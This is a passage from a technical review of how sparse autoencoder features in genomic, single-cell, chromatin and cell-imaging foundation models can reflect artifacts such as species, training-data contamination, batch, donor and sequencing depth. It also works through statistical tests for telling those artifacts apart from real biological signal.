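Ding and Steinhardt measured likelihoods rather than SAE features, so their percentages show that species affects the output but not how many features track species. A feature could be part of the reason for the effect. Researchers could test this by ablating a suspected clade feature and checking whether the gap in likelihood between species narrows. If the gap stays the same, the feature may mark the clade without contributing much to the bias.

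Later work supports the concern. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* cites evidence from Pugh and colleagues that accounting for phylogeny, the pattern of descent among species, broadly improves predictions of mutations' effects. It also suggests that small models may avoid some of the bias because they lack the capacity to memorize over-represented families.

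*Beyond Nativeness* (ICML 2026) found a dominant direction in the ESM models' embeddings that runs from well-modeled cellular proteins through viral proteins to shuffled and random sequences. The direction follows perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a sequence. A feature that fires on viral proteins might therefore track how unfamiliar they are to the model. Running shuffled cellular proteins through the SAE would test this, because a feature for unfamiliarity should fire on them too. However, perplexity and simple sequence features did not fully explain how well a linear classifier could separate viral proteins from others.

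### Ancestry and composition in Evo 2

In August 2025, Goodfire published *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, which reported that distances between bacterial species in Evo 2's activations track their distances on the evolutionary tree. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes a reproduction that took less than a week and used 2,458 species. The researchers sampled 4,000-base regions covering about 5% of each genome and took activations from layer 24 of the 7-billion-parameter model. They averaged these over the last 2,000 bases of each region, then over regions, to get one vector per species.

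They compared the vectors with the tree in three ways. The simplest was the cosine distance between two species' vectors. For the second, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbors and measured the shortest path through these links, which can follow a curved surface. For the third, they learned a projection to ten dimensions in which angles match tree distances as closely as possible.

| Distance compared with the tree | Correlation, Goodfire | Correlation, reproduction |
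|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbors | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Learned ten-dimensional projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

Goodfire measured the 0.98 on held-out clades containing about 20% of species. The reproduction scored its projection on the same species used to fit it, which should have been easier, so the gap is larger than it appears in the last row. The researchers suspect that their choice of species caused the gap, since the species came from three files of Evo 2's training data and may have covered the tree unevenly. The reproduction supports the general finding but leaves its strength uncertain.

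Even a correlation of 0.98 on held-out clades would not show whether a projection reflects ancestry or only composition. Related species inherit similar GC content and codon use, so a projection could recover much of the tree from these alone. Averaging embeddings across a sequence makes this more likely, as *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) explains for a network that builds evolutionary trees. If each position's embedding represents only its base, the average over a long sequence contains only base composition. The researchers instead compared species position by position, which in the same simple case gives the share of aligned bases that match, and found that this change was crucial to performance.

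Evo 2's activations represent more than single bases, so their averages can also reflect codon use and k-mer frequencies. The sampled regions come from different parts of each genome, so they can't be compared position by position. To separate ancestry from composition, researchers could predict tree distances from 6-mer frequencies alone, then measure how much adding the activations improves the prediction. They could also examine distant relatives with similar composition and close relatives whose composition has diverged. If Evo 2 represents ancestry itself, distances between its activations should follow the tree in both cases.

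Evo 2's map of species may also reflect human taxonomy, as well as patterns in the sequences, because its training data included explicit labels. In the later phase of training, sequences had a text tag giving the organism's lineage every 131,000 bases. The reproduction left these tags out of its inputs, but the model had already been trained on them alongside DNA.

### The species mix in an SAE's training data

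The data for training the SAE also determine whether a species feature appears. Suppose that a share p of tokens comes from a clade whose activations are all shifted by a distance δ. A constant term can absorb the average shift, which leaves an average squared error of

$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

The error is zero when all the data come from one clade, so learning a clade feature would not reduce it. The error is largest, at δ²/4, when the data are split evenly. An SAE trained only on human DNA can therefore represent the model's species information in its constant term, while an SAE trained on mixed species is more likely to learn a feature for it.

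Goodfire trained its Evo 2 SAE on an even mix of eukaryotes and prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea), hoping to find both domain-specific and general features. It used only high-quality reference genomes, which should also reduce contamination. The SAE is publicly available as *Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2*, so other researchers can test its features within clades.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, the ICML 2026 study of Evo 2, found that SAEs trained on several species recovered human genomic annotations better, as did SAEs trained on longer sequences. Mixed-species data may help because genes and regulatory elements recur across species more than many repeats do, which would favor features for function over features for human repeats. Of the 42 evaluations in which SAE features beat raw activations, 26 reached an F1 above 0.7.

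Longer sequences could also strengthen clade features, since Evo 2 needed thousands of bases to recognize the ciliate code. The benchmark would not detect this because all its annotations are human, so a feature for mammals would fire everywhere and match none of them. Differences between clades therefore can't confound the F1 scores, but high scores are also not evidence that a feature works the same way in other species.

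### The CMV enhancer in the Nucleotide Transformer

Cytomegalovirus (CMV) is a common human herpesvirus. Its enhancer, a piece of DNA that strongly increases the activity of nearby genes, is a standard laboratory tool. Biologists put it in plasmids, small circles of DNA that carry genes into cells, to make mammalian cells produce large amounts of a protein.

*Decode-gLM* (2025), from the University of Oxford, describes SAEs trained on Nucleotide Transformer models of several sizes. Across layers and models, the SAEs identified more than 100 functional annotations. One was the CMV enhancer, even though the models' developers had excluded viral genomes from the training data. The researchers traced the signal to contaminated reference databases, where viral sequence was labeled as belonging to other organisms and so had entered the training data.

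The researchers also probed a Nucleotide Transformer with random weights, which confirmed that the SAEs' features came from pretraining. An SAE can recover the input tokens even from a model that has learned nothing, as with Simon and Zou's shuffled ESM-2, so if the random model had supported the feature equally well, the feature could have come from the input alone.

However, the random-model check cannot distinguish contamination from biology, because the model learns both during pretraining. A trained model might respond to the enhancer even if the enhancer were absent from its training data, because the enhancer contains several binding sites for human transcription factors, including NF-κB and CREB, that also occur throughout the human genome. Tracing the signal to the training records showed that it came from contamination.

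The feature was real in that the model had learned to recognize a piece of DNA with a known function, so annotation matching alone would have counted it as a success. But the model had been trained on viral DNA, so it would have been false to claim that it had inferred viral gene regulation from the genomes of other organisms. The feature was still useful because it showed that viruses had not been fully excluded from the training data.

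*Decode-gLM* also reports a group of features related to HIV. A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first to group related features, contained a more abstract feature connected to several HIV annotations. These features may also come from plasmid contamination, because biologists often deliver genes with lentiviral vectors, which contain several pieces of HIV. Another possible source is ordinary retroviral DNA in host genomes, which shares some of HIV's organization.

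### How to audit for contamination

To check a feature for contamination, a researcher can start with the sequences that activate it most strongly. These should come from both the training data and the test set, because the contaminated record may be in only one of them. The researcher can then use BLAST to compare the active region with UniVec, a public database of vector and adapter sequences, and with genomes from distant species. If part of a fish genome matches a vector almost perfectly, for example, that suggests contamination.

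The sequence flanking a viral match helps identify its source. Plasmids often carry an antibiotic-resistance gene and a bacterial origin of replication, so finding these beside a viral enhancer points strongly to a laboratory construct. Viral DNA surrounded by ordinary host sequence could instead be a real insertion. Retroviruses have left copies throughout the human genome, so a search that treated every viral match as contamination would wrongly remove them. Comparing independent assemblies of the same species helps distinguish insertions from contamination, since a real insertion should usually appear in more than one assembly, while a contaminant from one laboratory should not.

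Contamination can also undermine the clade tests. If the same vector has entered records for a fish, a beetle and a bacterium, a feature for that vector will fire in three distant clades, which would look like evidence of a deeply conserved function. Removing near-duplicates across species, not just within them, would expose the problem, because sequences separated by a billion years of evolution should rarely be almost identical over hundreds of bases.

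Checks on a whole category of sequence can miss contamination of this size. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from Evo 2's training data, then confirmed that the model had high perplexity on such viruses and that its likelihoods did not correlate with the fitness of proteins from viruses that infect humans. This is good evidence that Evo 2 models these viruses poorly in general. But the CMV enhancer makes up only about 400 of the virus's 235,000 bases. If Evo 2 had a perplexity of 3.86 on the rest of the genome and predicted the enhancer perfectly, its perplexity on the whole genome would fall only to 3.85.

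A more sensitive check compares how well the model predicts viral sequences that laboratories commonly use with how well it predicts the rest of the same virus. If it predicts the CMV enhancer much better than neighboring viral DNA that vectors rarely include, plasmids are the likely source. If it predicts both equally well, whole viral genomes may have entered the training data. The check requires only the model's predictions, so outside researchers can run it without the training data.

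## Batch, donor and sequencing depth in single-cell models

Single-cell models take as input measurements of how active each gene is in a cell, rather than a sequence of letters. These measurements vary from run to run because the laboratory work that produces them varies. Public repositories hold data on more than 100 million cells, according to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*. These data come from many laboratories, protocols and donors. A model trained on them can learn to recognize the experiment a cell came from, just as a genome model can learn to recognize a species.

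### From tissue to a table of counts

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in thousands of separate cells. In the widely used droplet method, researchers break up a tissue with enzymes and trap the cells in droplets, ideally one per droplet. Each droplet also contains a bead covered in short DNA tags. One part of the tag, the barcode, is the same on every tag on a bead and identifies the cell. Another part differs from molecule to molecule, so software can count each original molecule once, however many copies of it the sequencer reads. The output is a table of counts, mostly zeros, with a row for each gene and a column for each cell.

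Unwanted variation can enter at every step:

| Source | What happens | What a feature for it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | People differ in sex, age, genotype and health | A program specific to a tissue or disease |
| Dissociation stress | Cells switch on stress genes, such as FOS and HSPA1A, while the enzymes work | A response to heat or injury in the body |
| Ambient RNA | RNA from burst cells gets into every droplet | T cells that make hemoglobin |
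| Doublets | Two cells share a droplet and a barcode | A new, hybrid cell type |
| Chemistry | Kits capture different parts of RNA molecules, with different efficiency | A gene program that differs between studies |
| Sequencing depth | Fewer reads reveal fewer genes | A less active cell state |

Donor differences are biological, but they act like a batch effect when a researcher wants to compare something else, such as two tissues.

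In single-cell data, artifacts can easily resemble a known pathway, so a feature that tracks one may match an existing label. Suppose that 5% of a T cell's 5,000 counted RNA molecules are ambient, and that hemoglobin makes up a fifth of the ambient RNA in that run. The T cell then seems to contain 50 hemoglobin RNA molecules. A feature that picks up this signal would match the label "oxygen transport", although it tracks how many red blood cells burst during preparation. Similarly, a dissociation-stress feature would match "response to heat", although the cells switched on those genes in the laboratory.

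### How depth becomes position and length

Sequencing depth affects Geneformer's ranked gene lists in two ways, even though the ranking appears to avoid the problem. As *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* explains, Geneformer ranks genes by their expression relative to their abundance across the training data. If sequencing a cell twice as deeply doubled every count, the order would stay the same. But real counts are small whole numbers, so the scaling isn't exact.

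The first is its length. If a gene supplies a share p of a cell's RNA and the experiment counts N molecules from that cell, the chance of detecting the gene is about

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - e^{-Np}$$

A gene that supplies one in 5,000 of a cell's RNA molecules has a 33% chance of being detected when 2,000 molecules are counted and an 86% chance when 10,000 are counted. Undetected genes are left out of the model's input list, which is limited to 4,096 genes in one recent version. A token at position 2,500 therefore exists only in cells with at least 2,500 detected genes, so a feature that responds to late positions also responds to deeply sequenced cells.

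Sequencing depth also changes the order of the genes. Suppose that gene A is typically three times as abundant as gene B. A deeply sequenced cell has 12 detected molecules of A and 3 of B, which gives scaled values of 12/3 = 4 and 3/1 = 3, so A comes first. Shallower sequencing of the same cell may detect only one molecule of each, which gives 1/3 and 1, so B comes first. B will precede A in every cell with one detected molecule of each, whatever the cell's biology. Most genes detected in a shallowly sequenced cell have only one molecule, so much of the cell's list follows a fixed order set by the training data.

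scGPT sorts expression values into bins. It can also receive information about the experimental condition or the type of measurement, so a batch label may be part of the input itself. Its input is typically limited to 1,200 genes, which researchers often choose because they vary most within a dataset. Two datasets can then give the model largely different genes. scFoundation, a third model, reads expression as continuous values, but its encoder processes only genes with nonzero counts, according to *Prediction of gene regulatory connections with joint single-cell foundation models*. The length of its input therefore also depends on how many genes the experiment detected.

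The number of detected genes depends partly on biology, since large or dividing cells contain more RNA. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers can take deeply sequenced cells and randomly discard, for example, four out of five molecules. The cell is the same, so a feature whose activity changes sharply must depend on depth. The feature may still not represent depth itself, because a feature for a weakly expressed gene will also weaken when that gene is no longer detected. A second version of the test can keep all the molecules from the feature's most important genes and discard molecules only from the others.

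### Technical features in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer

In October 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reported SAE features for both biological and technical signals in scGPT and scFoundation. A 2026 revision added Geneformer. The features were present in the pretrained models before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a dataset from two laboratories could teach a model to tell the laboratories apart, but this result shows that at least some technical features come from pretraining. The models encoded the information differently, which the researchers link to differences in training and architecture.

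The October version also found that many features captured a cell type across several studies, but often no single feature represented that cell type in general. A researcher looking for a T-cell feature might find several, each for T cells from only some of the studies. This could come from a weakness in the foundation models or from the SAE.

Suppose that being a T cell shifts a cell's activation by a distance δ in one direction, and that coming from study 1 shifts it by δ at a right angle to the first. An SAE can represent both shifts with a T-cell feature and a study-1 feature, each with strength δ, for a total of 2δ. It can also use a single "T cell in study 1" feature that points halfway between the two directions and has strength √2·δ, or about 1.41δ. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the combined feature has a lower L1 penalty. It also has an advantage in a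 TopK SAE, because it uses one of the k slots instead of two.

With 45 cell types and 10 studies, an SAE needs 55 features to represent cell type and study separately, or 450 to represent every combination. A dictionary of several thousand features has room for the 450, so the foundation model may have a general T-cell direction even if no single SAE feature represents it. Researchers can check by subtracting the average B-cell activation from the average T-cell activation within each study. If the resulting vectors are nearly parallel across studies, the model represents the difference in a general way, and the SAE has split it into study-specific features.

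The researchers then changed feature values inside the models, a technique called steering, and report that this reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the core biological signal. They described the features as causally related to the models' behavior in the October version, but more cautiously as functionally related in the 2026 revision.

The amount of biological signal left after steering depends on the angle between the technical and biological directions. If the cosine of this angle is c and an intervention removes everything along the technical direction, a biological difference keeps a fraction √(1 − c²) of its size. At c = 0.3 it keeps 95%, but at c = 0.8 it keeps only 60%. Differences between major cell types are large and can still be detected after such a loss, but a subtler difference, such as the response of one cell type to a drug, may not be. Tests of steering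 therefore need to check that it preserves a difference within a cell type as well as the separation of cell types.

### The 70% rule for tissue and patient features

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, used information about each cell's origin to label features. They trained TopK SAEs on scGPT and on scVI, a smaller model that is not a transformer. The SAEs received one activation vector per cell, so each feature describes a whole cell rather than a gene. The data came from two collections of immune cells:

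| | Tabula Sapiens Immune | Cross-tissue Immune Cell Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 592,317 | 329,762 |
| Patients | 28 | 12 |
| Tissues | 74 | 17 |
| Cell types | 45 | 45 |

Claye and colleagues called a feature tissue-specific if at least 70% of the cells that activated it came from one tissue, and they defined patient-specific and cell-type-specific features the same way. A large proportion of the features in both models were cell-type-specific.

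The 70% rule is easy to apply, but it depends heavily on how common each label is. If a patient supplied a share s of the cells, a feature reaches 70% only if its frequency in that patient's cells, divided by its frequency in all other cells, is at least

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{1-s}{s}$$

If all 28 patients in Tabula Sapiens Immune supplied equal numbers of cells, a feature would have to be 63 times as common in one patient's cells as in everyone else's to get a patient label. With 12 equal patients, it would have to be about 26 times as common. A feature that is 20 times as common would get no patient label in either dataset, although 43% of its active cells would come from that patient in the first and 65% in the second. For a label that covers 65% of cells, a ratio of 1.3 is enough. The rule therefore undercounts donor features and favors common cell types. Reporting the ratio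 itself would avoid both problems.

The rule also cannot detect a variable that spans several donors, and the cell labels do not include the sequencing run, chemistry or depth. If a feature tracks a kit that a laboratory used for ten donors, its active cells will be spread over all ten, and it will appear to have no particular origin. Tissue labels can also mislead, because if only one donor supplied a tissue, a feature for that donor's cells from a particular processing day will look like a tissue feature.

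### Why nearly half of the features had no interpretation

To find out which genes drive a feature, Claye and colleagues started with a cell that activates it strongly. They found the most similar cells that do not activate it, then replaced the first cell's expression of each gene in turn with the value from those cells. The drop in the feature's activity is that gene's score. They averaged the scores over ten strongly activating cells to rank the genes. Replacing the top-ranked genes weakened features more than replacing genes chosen by ordinary differential expression, which only identifies genes that differ between active and inactive cells.

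An immunologist examined 20 random features from each model without knowing which were SAE features and which were single neurons. The SAE features and their matches to Gene Ontology pathways were easier to interpret. Still, nearly half of the SAE features could not be interpreted either by the immunologist or through pathway analysis. Claye and colleagues suggest that gaps in biological knowledge may explain some of them.

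The input format is another likely cause. The average Gene Ontology biological process includes only 3.6 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT received, so a feature can follow a process closely and still fail the enrichment test because the input contains too few of that process's genes. The judgments also come from one expert and cover 20 features per model, so any percentage based on them has a standard error of about 11 points.

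Technical features could account for some of the rest. The replacement method does not rule them out, because it shows which genes a feature depends on but not why those genes differ between cells. For a dissociation-stress feature, for example, it would correctly return the stress genes. Choosing comparison cells from the same donor and run would make the method more informative, because genes that differ only between runs would then get low scores. If nearly every cell in a run activated the feature, the lack of comparison cells would suggest a batch feature.

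### Matching features between two atlases

A feature that appears in only one laboratory's data may be a quirk of that laboratory, so Claye and colleagues also compared the SAEs trained on the two atlases. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features one-to-one, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. The scVI features matched better than the scGPT features. Some close pairs had similar interpretations even when their most important genes differed. In one pair, the features shared none of their top ten genes, but the genes belonged to the same family.

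SAEs trained on one atlas also reconstructed activations from the other slightly less well, and the drop was larger for scGPT. Claye and colleagues suspect that the choice of input genes is responsible, because only 250 of the 1,200 genes used as scGPT input were the same in both atlases. Differences between the two scGPT dictionaries may therefore have little to do with the cells. For scVI, gene names in the Cross-tissue atlas matched only 3,896 of the model's 8,000 input genes.

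The comparison between the models also needs a correction for chance. The algorithm pairs features whether or not they correspond, and close matches are more likely by chance in fewer dimensions. scVI represents a cell with 50 numbers, and each of its SAEs had nearly 490 active features. A random direction's best match among 490 others in 50 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.4. For scGPT, with 512 dimensions and roughly 4,000 active features, the figure is about 0.16. This difference could account for part of scVI's apparent stability.

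A close match across atlases is good evidence that a feature is not a quirk of one dataset, but the feature could still be an artifact that both share. Both atlases contain dissociated human tissue, so features for dissociation stress, doublets or low depth could match as closely as features for cell types. The lack of a match does not prove that a feature is technical, because one atlas covers many more tissues than the other.

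### Simulated batches

In real data, nobody knows the full list of variables that produced the counts. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated data in which they are known. The larger simulation had 100 gene programs, 40 cell types, 3 batches and 20,000 genes. It produced each cell in three steps:

$$x' = x + b, \qquad x'' = x' \times a, \qquad y = M x''$$

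Here x holds the activity of the 100 programs, and b is a shift that depends on the cell's batch. The cell type determines the mask a, which keeps each program on with probability 0.3 and otherwise sets it to zero. M connects each program to each gene with probability 0.1, and y contains the resulting gene counts.

Schuster trained autoencoders on 90,000 simulated cells, then used linear regression to test how well different variables could be recovered from the networks' internal representations. The final program activities x″ were recovered most accurately, followed by cell type, batch, the batch-shifted programs x′ and finally the original programs x. The networks thus represented batch more accurately than the underlying biology it had distorted.

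This ordering fits how the simulation works. A program that is off in a cell type affects no genes there, so no method could recover its original activity from those cells. The batch shift, by contrast, affects every active program and therefore most genes. A weak technical effect spread over thousands of genes can be easier for a model to learn than a strong biological one that affects a few cell types.

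Schuster then trained SAEs on these representations. Individual features recovered the observed genes and the final programs x″ almost perfectly, but no individual feature represented an original program x. For variables known in advance, the SAEs did not significantly outperform principal component analysis, independent component analysis or singular value decomposition, which are much simpler methods. Researchers who only want to find a known batch variable may therefore not need an SAE, though SAEs may have an advantage in finding variables that nobody has labeled.

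The simulation assigns batches and cell types independently, so every cell type occurs in every batch. This leaves out the hardest case, in which some cell types come almost entirely from one laboratory, as may happen in real studies.

Schuster also trained an SAE on Geneformer activations from human bone marrow. Of its 7,073 active features, 5,290 (75%) matched at least one Gene Ontology term. That is far above the 52% in Kendiukhov's atlas of Geneformer features, but the test was easier to pass. Schuster compared the cells where a feature was most active with cells where its activity was zero, and recorded every term with a p-value below 0.01. The matches covered 2,596 different terms, so at least that many were tested, and chance alone would produce about 26 matches per feature if the p-values were accurate. The observed average was 49. Schuster also did not match the two groups for sequencing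 depth or donor. If a feature tracks depth, hundreds of genes may differ between the groups, and some of them will belong to a pathway.

### Adjusting for expression level

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, measured how much of an apparent biological signal remains after accounting for simple properties of each gene. Kendiukhov evaluated attention, not SAE features. Researchers have used the strength of attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov tested these scores against TRRUST, a database of known regulatory pairs, using AUROC, the probability that a known pair scores higher than another pair (0.5 by chance).

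Kendiukhov removed the part of each score that was predictable from a gene's mean expression, variance and dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which the experiment failed to detect the gene. Dropout depends directly on sequencing depth.

| Cells and score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Leukemia cells (K562), Geneformer attention | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Leukemia cells (K562), correlation between genes | 0.63 | 0.62 |
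| Retinal cells (RPE1), Geneformer attention | 0.722 | 0.527 |
| Retinal cells (RPE1), correlation between genes | 0.656 | 0.692 |

Attention lost about 76% of its above-chance signal in the first cell line and 88% in the second, while plain correlation lost little or improved. In a separate test, Kendiukhov predicted which genes change when researchers switch off another gene. Variance alone reached an AUROC of 0.88 in K562 cells, compared with 0.70 for attention. Adding attention to the three gene properties did not improve the predictions.

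Adjusting for mean expression may also remove real regulation, because a regulator can raise the mean expression of its targets. The effect of adjustment also depends on the analysis. Elsewhere in the paper, Kendiukhov reports that changes in attention patterns from layer to layer kept 97% of their TRRUST signal after adjustment. In K562 cells, a linear model based on the three properties explained 3% of the variation in attention scores, while a model built from decision trees explained 23%. A linear correction for depth or expression, such as an ordinary partial correlation, could therefore leave much of a confound in place.

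The evaluation also includes an audit of whether batch and donor leak into regulatory scores. The audit uses correlations between genes, so its results concern the limits of the expression data and do not carry over directly to SAE features. A similar audit of an SAE would measure how well its features predict batch or donor among cells of the same type.

### Cell lines and tissue in EpiBERT

The same problems affect other measurements of cells. ATAC-seq measures which parts of a cell's DNA are accessible to proteins that regulate genes. EpiBERT (Javed, Weingarten and colleagues, 2025, *A Multi-Modal Transformer for Cell Type-Agnostic Regulatory Predictions*) takes a DNA sequence and ATAC-seq data and learns to predict hidden parts of the accessibility signal.

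*What Does a Chromatin Foundation Model Know About a Petri Dish?* tests whether EpiBERT distinguishes cells grown in a dish from cells taken from the body. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on several layers, using six matched conditions from the blood, liver and lymph lineages. They ranked features by a Context Divergence Score, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* describes as a t-statistic for the contrast between the two contexts. The number of significant features rose from 57 in an early layer to 215 in a late one.

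*Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that ablating these features had a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.79). Steering activations from one context toward the other closed 11.2% of the gap in predictions, 4.5 times as much as random steering. The features therefore affect the model's output, although most of the gap remained.

It is harder to say what the features represent. If each of the six conditions comes from one experiment, every comparison between a cell line and a tissue is also a comparison between two datasets, which may differ in laboratory, sequencing depth, donor and DNA quality. Tissue also contains a mixture of cell types, while a cell line contains one, and many cell lines come from tumors. A feature that tracks any of these differences would look like a feature that distinguishes cells grown in culture from cells in the body.

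The significance test does little to rule this out. If it treats stretches of the genome as separate samples, it has thousands of data points but still only six conditions. With 10,000 stretches per context, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations gives a t-statistic of about 5, which would stay significant after correction for thousands of features. A small difference in sequencing depth could easily have an effect that large.

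The researchers also found that the features favor binding sites for proteins that define each lineage, such as HNF4A in liver and SPI1 in blood, which is evidence that the features involve real regulatory DNA. But liver cell lines commonly retain HNF4A activity, so the match is better at distinguishing liver from blood than cultured cells from tissue. Data on the same cell line from several laboratories would be more informative, because a feature should behave the same way across laboratories only if it represents cell culture rather than a particular dataset.

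### Plate effects in OpenPhenom

OpenPhenom is a model trained on microscope images of cells. To produce these images, researchers disable a gene or apply a drug, then stain the cells and photograph them on plates with many small wells. Plates differ in staining, cell density and other conditions, so images from the same plate can resemble one another even when the treatments differ.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, tried to separate biological from technical variation in OpenPhenom without using batch labels. They whitened the model's activations, which makes the components uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They then applied independent component analysis (ICA), which rotates the axes to make the components as independent as possible. To test the result, they trained a classifier to tell cells with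 a disabled gene from untreated controls and evaluated it on the held-out 20% of plates.

Holding out whole plates is essential here because some plates contain only controls. A classifier could learn to recognize those plates and label everything on them as a control, which would raise its accuracy on plates in the training data but not on new ones.

| Disabled gene | Original activations | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
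|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

ICA gave the highest AUROC for all six genes that Nelson and colleagues tested, including the three in the table. The gain over the original activations ranged from 0.012 to 0.067.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that ICA disentangles batch effects from biology. The results are consistent with that, but a rotation removes no information. Their classifier uses decision trees, which split on one component at a time, so it benefits when a biological signal lines up with a single component. That alignment would help even if the plate signal were still mixed into the same component. After ICA, the most useful quarter of the components also predicted the gene's effect better relative to the rest, but most of that improvement came from whitening alone.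 Measuring how well each component predicts the plate would test the conclusion more directly.

### When batch and biology cannot be separated

Suppose that every patient sample comes from laboratory A and every healthy sample from laboratory B. A feature's average activity in a sample can be written as

$$f = \mu + \beta D + \gamma L + \text{noise}$$

where D is 1 for patients, L is 1 for laboratory A, β is the effect of the disease and γ is the effect of the laboratory. Because D and L are equal in every sample, the equation reduces to μ + (β + γ)D. The data determine the sum of β and γ and nothing more. If the feature is 5 units higher in patients, the disease may account for all 5, or for 1 while the laboratory accounts for 4. The disease effect could even be negative.

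More cells, a larger SAE, batch correction, steering and ICA cannot solve this problem, because the missing information was never collected. Removing all differences between the laboratories also removes the disease signal, and separating the two requires outside assumptions about which genes the disease can affect.

Partial overlap helps, but less than it might seem. Suppose that 19 of 20 patient samples come from laboratory A and 19 of 20 healthy samples from laboratory B. The correlation r between disease and laboratory is then 0.9. Compared with a balanced design, the variance of the estimated disease effect increases by a factor of

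$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.3$$

The study would need about five times as many samples to reach the same precision. The estimate would also depend heavily on the two samples that break the pattern, so the conclusion may be wrong if either is unusual.

Large numbers of cells can hide how little independent evidence there is. Cells from one donor share a genotype, a medical history and usually a processing day. If ρ is the correlation between cells from the same donor, then n donors with m cells each provide about as much information about an average across donors as this many independent cells:

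$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 12 donors, 1,000 cells per donor and a correlation of only ρ = 0.05 between cells from the same donor, the 12,000 cells provide about as much information as 235 independent cells. Sequencing a million cells per donor would raise this to no more than 240, so increasing it substantially would require more donors.

The most reliable solution is to plan the experiment so that the variables do not coincide. Two laboratories can each process half of the same sample, which shows how much the laboratory changes a feature. A laboratory can also mix cells from patients and healthy donors in one run, then use genetic variants in the RNA to identify each cell's donor. These cells share the same chemistry, ambient RNA and sequencing depth. If the cells are mixed after dissociation, the donors' tissues still need the same treatment up to that point, because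 dissociation stress can differ between them.

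## Tests that separate an artifact from biology

Researchers who study an existing model usually cannot redesign the experiments behind its training data, but they can still test its features. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources. Predicting a feature from technical variables needs only existing records. Control models, new SAEs and interventions take computing time, and laboratory experiments need the most resources.

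### Predicting a feature from technical variables

Researchers fit a model that predicts the feature's strength on each sample from the recorded technical variables alone, such as batch, donor, sequencing depth, length, position and GC content, then score it on new samples. Decision trees work better than a linear model here because they can find thresholds and combinations of variables. If the technical variables predict most of the feature's variation and adding the biological label improves the prediction little, the evidence favors an artifact.

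How strongly position predicts where a feature fires matters more than whether the prediction is statistically significant, because with enough residues, even a slight tendency to fire near one end of a protein is significant. Setlur and colleagues found that simple position labels were significant predictors for 62% of ESM-2 features in layer 2, 79% in layer 4 and 71% in layer 6. Few of the layer 4 features can be purely positional, since local geometry was also significant for 93% of them.

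If a technical variable does predict the feature, the next question is how much of the link to biology remains after adjusting for it. For a feature f, a disease d and a batch b, the partial correlation is

$$r_{fd\cdot b} = \frac{r_{fd} - r_{fb}\,r_{db}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fb}^2)(1-r_{db}^2)}}$$

Suppose the feature's correlation is 0.40 with the disease and 0.80 with the batch, and the correlation between disease and batch is 0.50. The numerator of the partial correlation between feature and disease, controlling for batch, is 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.50 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. The batch alone would produce the whole correlation of 0.40. If the feature's correlation with the disease were 0.55 instead, a partial correlation of 0.29 would remain.

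### Matching, shuffling and holding out laboratories

Researchers can make the same kind of adjustment without a formula by using matched negatives. For each sample where the feature is active, they pick one with the same technical properties where it is inactive, then compare how often the two groups carry the biological label. If the difference disappears, the feature fails the test.

The choice of negatives can make a protein feature that detects only amino acid type look like a zinc-binding feature. Suppose a feature fires on every cysteine and histidine, which together make up about 4% of residues, and that all zinc-binding residues are one or the other. The residues where it fires are then about 25 times as likely to bind zinc as residues overall. But if the negatives are limited to cysteines and histidines that don't bind zinc, the feature can't separate them from the zinc-binding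 ones, because it fires on both.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used matched negatives of this kind on Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. A language model had described 17 of Boltz-1's SAE features, usually by naming an amino acid and a context, such as zinc binding. All 17 claims about amino acids held up, as did 11 of the 16 claims about context that they could test against a background of the same amino acids. One feature fired on 9 of the 23 copies of a histidine-arginine-aspartate motif found in kinases, a 114-fold enrichment among histidines.

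Matching fails when suitable negatives do not exist, as when every cell in a run activates the feature.

A permutation test within strata shuffles the biological labels among samples that share a batch, donor or clade. Differences between batches are the same in every shuffle, so they cannot make the real result stand out. The feature fails if its real score is no better than most of the shuffled ones. The test needs both patients and controls in each laboratory, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing. It also needs enough samples. A laboratory with three patients and three controls allows only 20 arrangements, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

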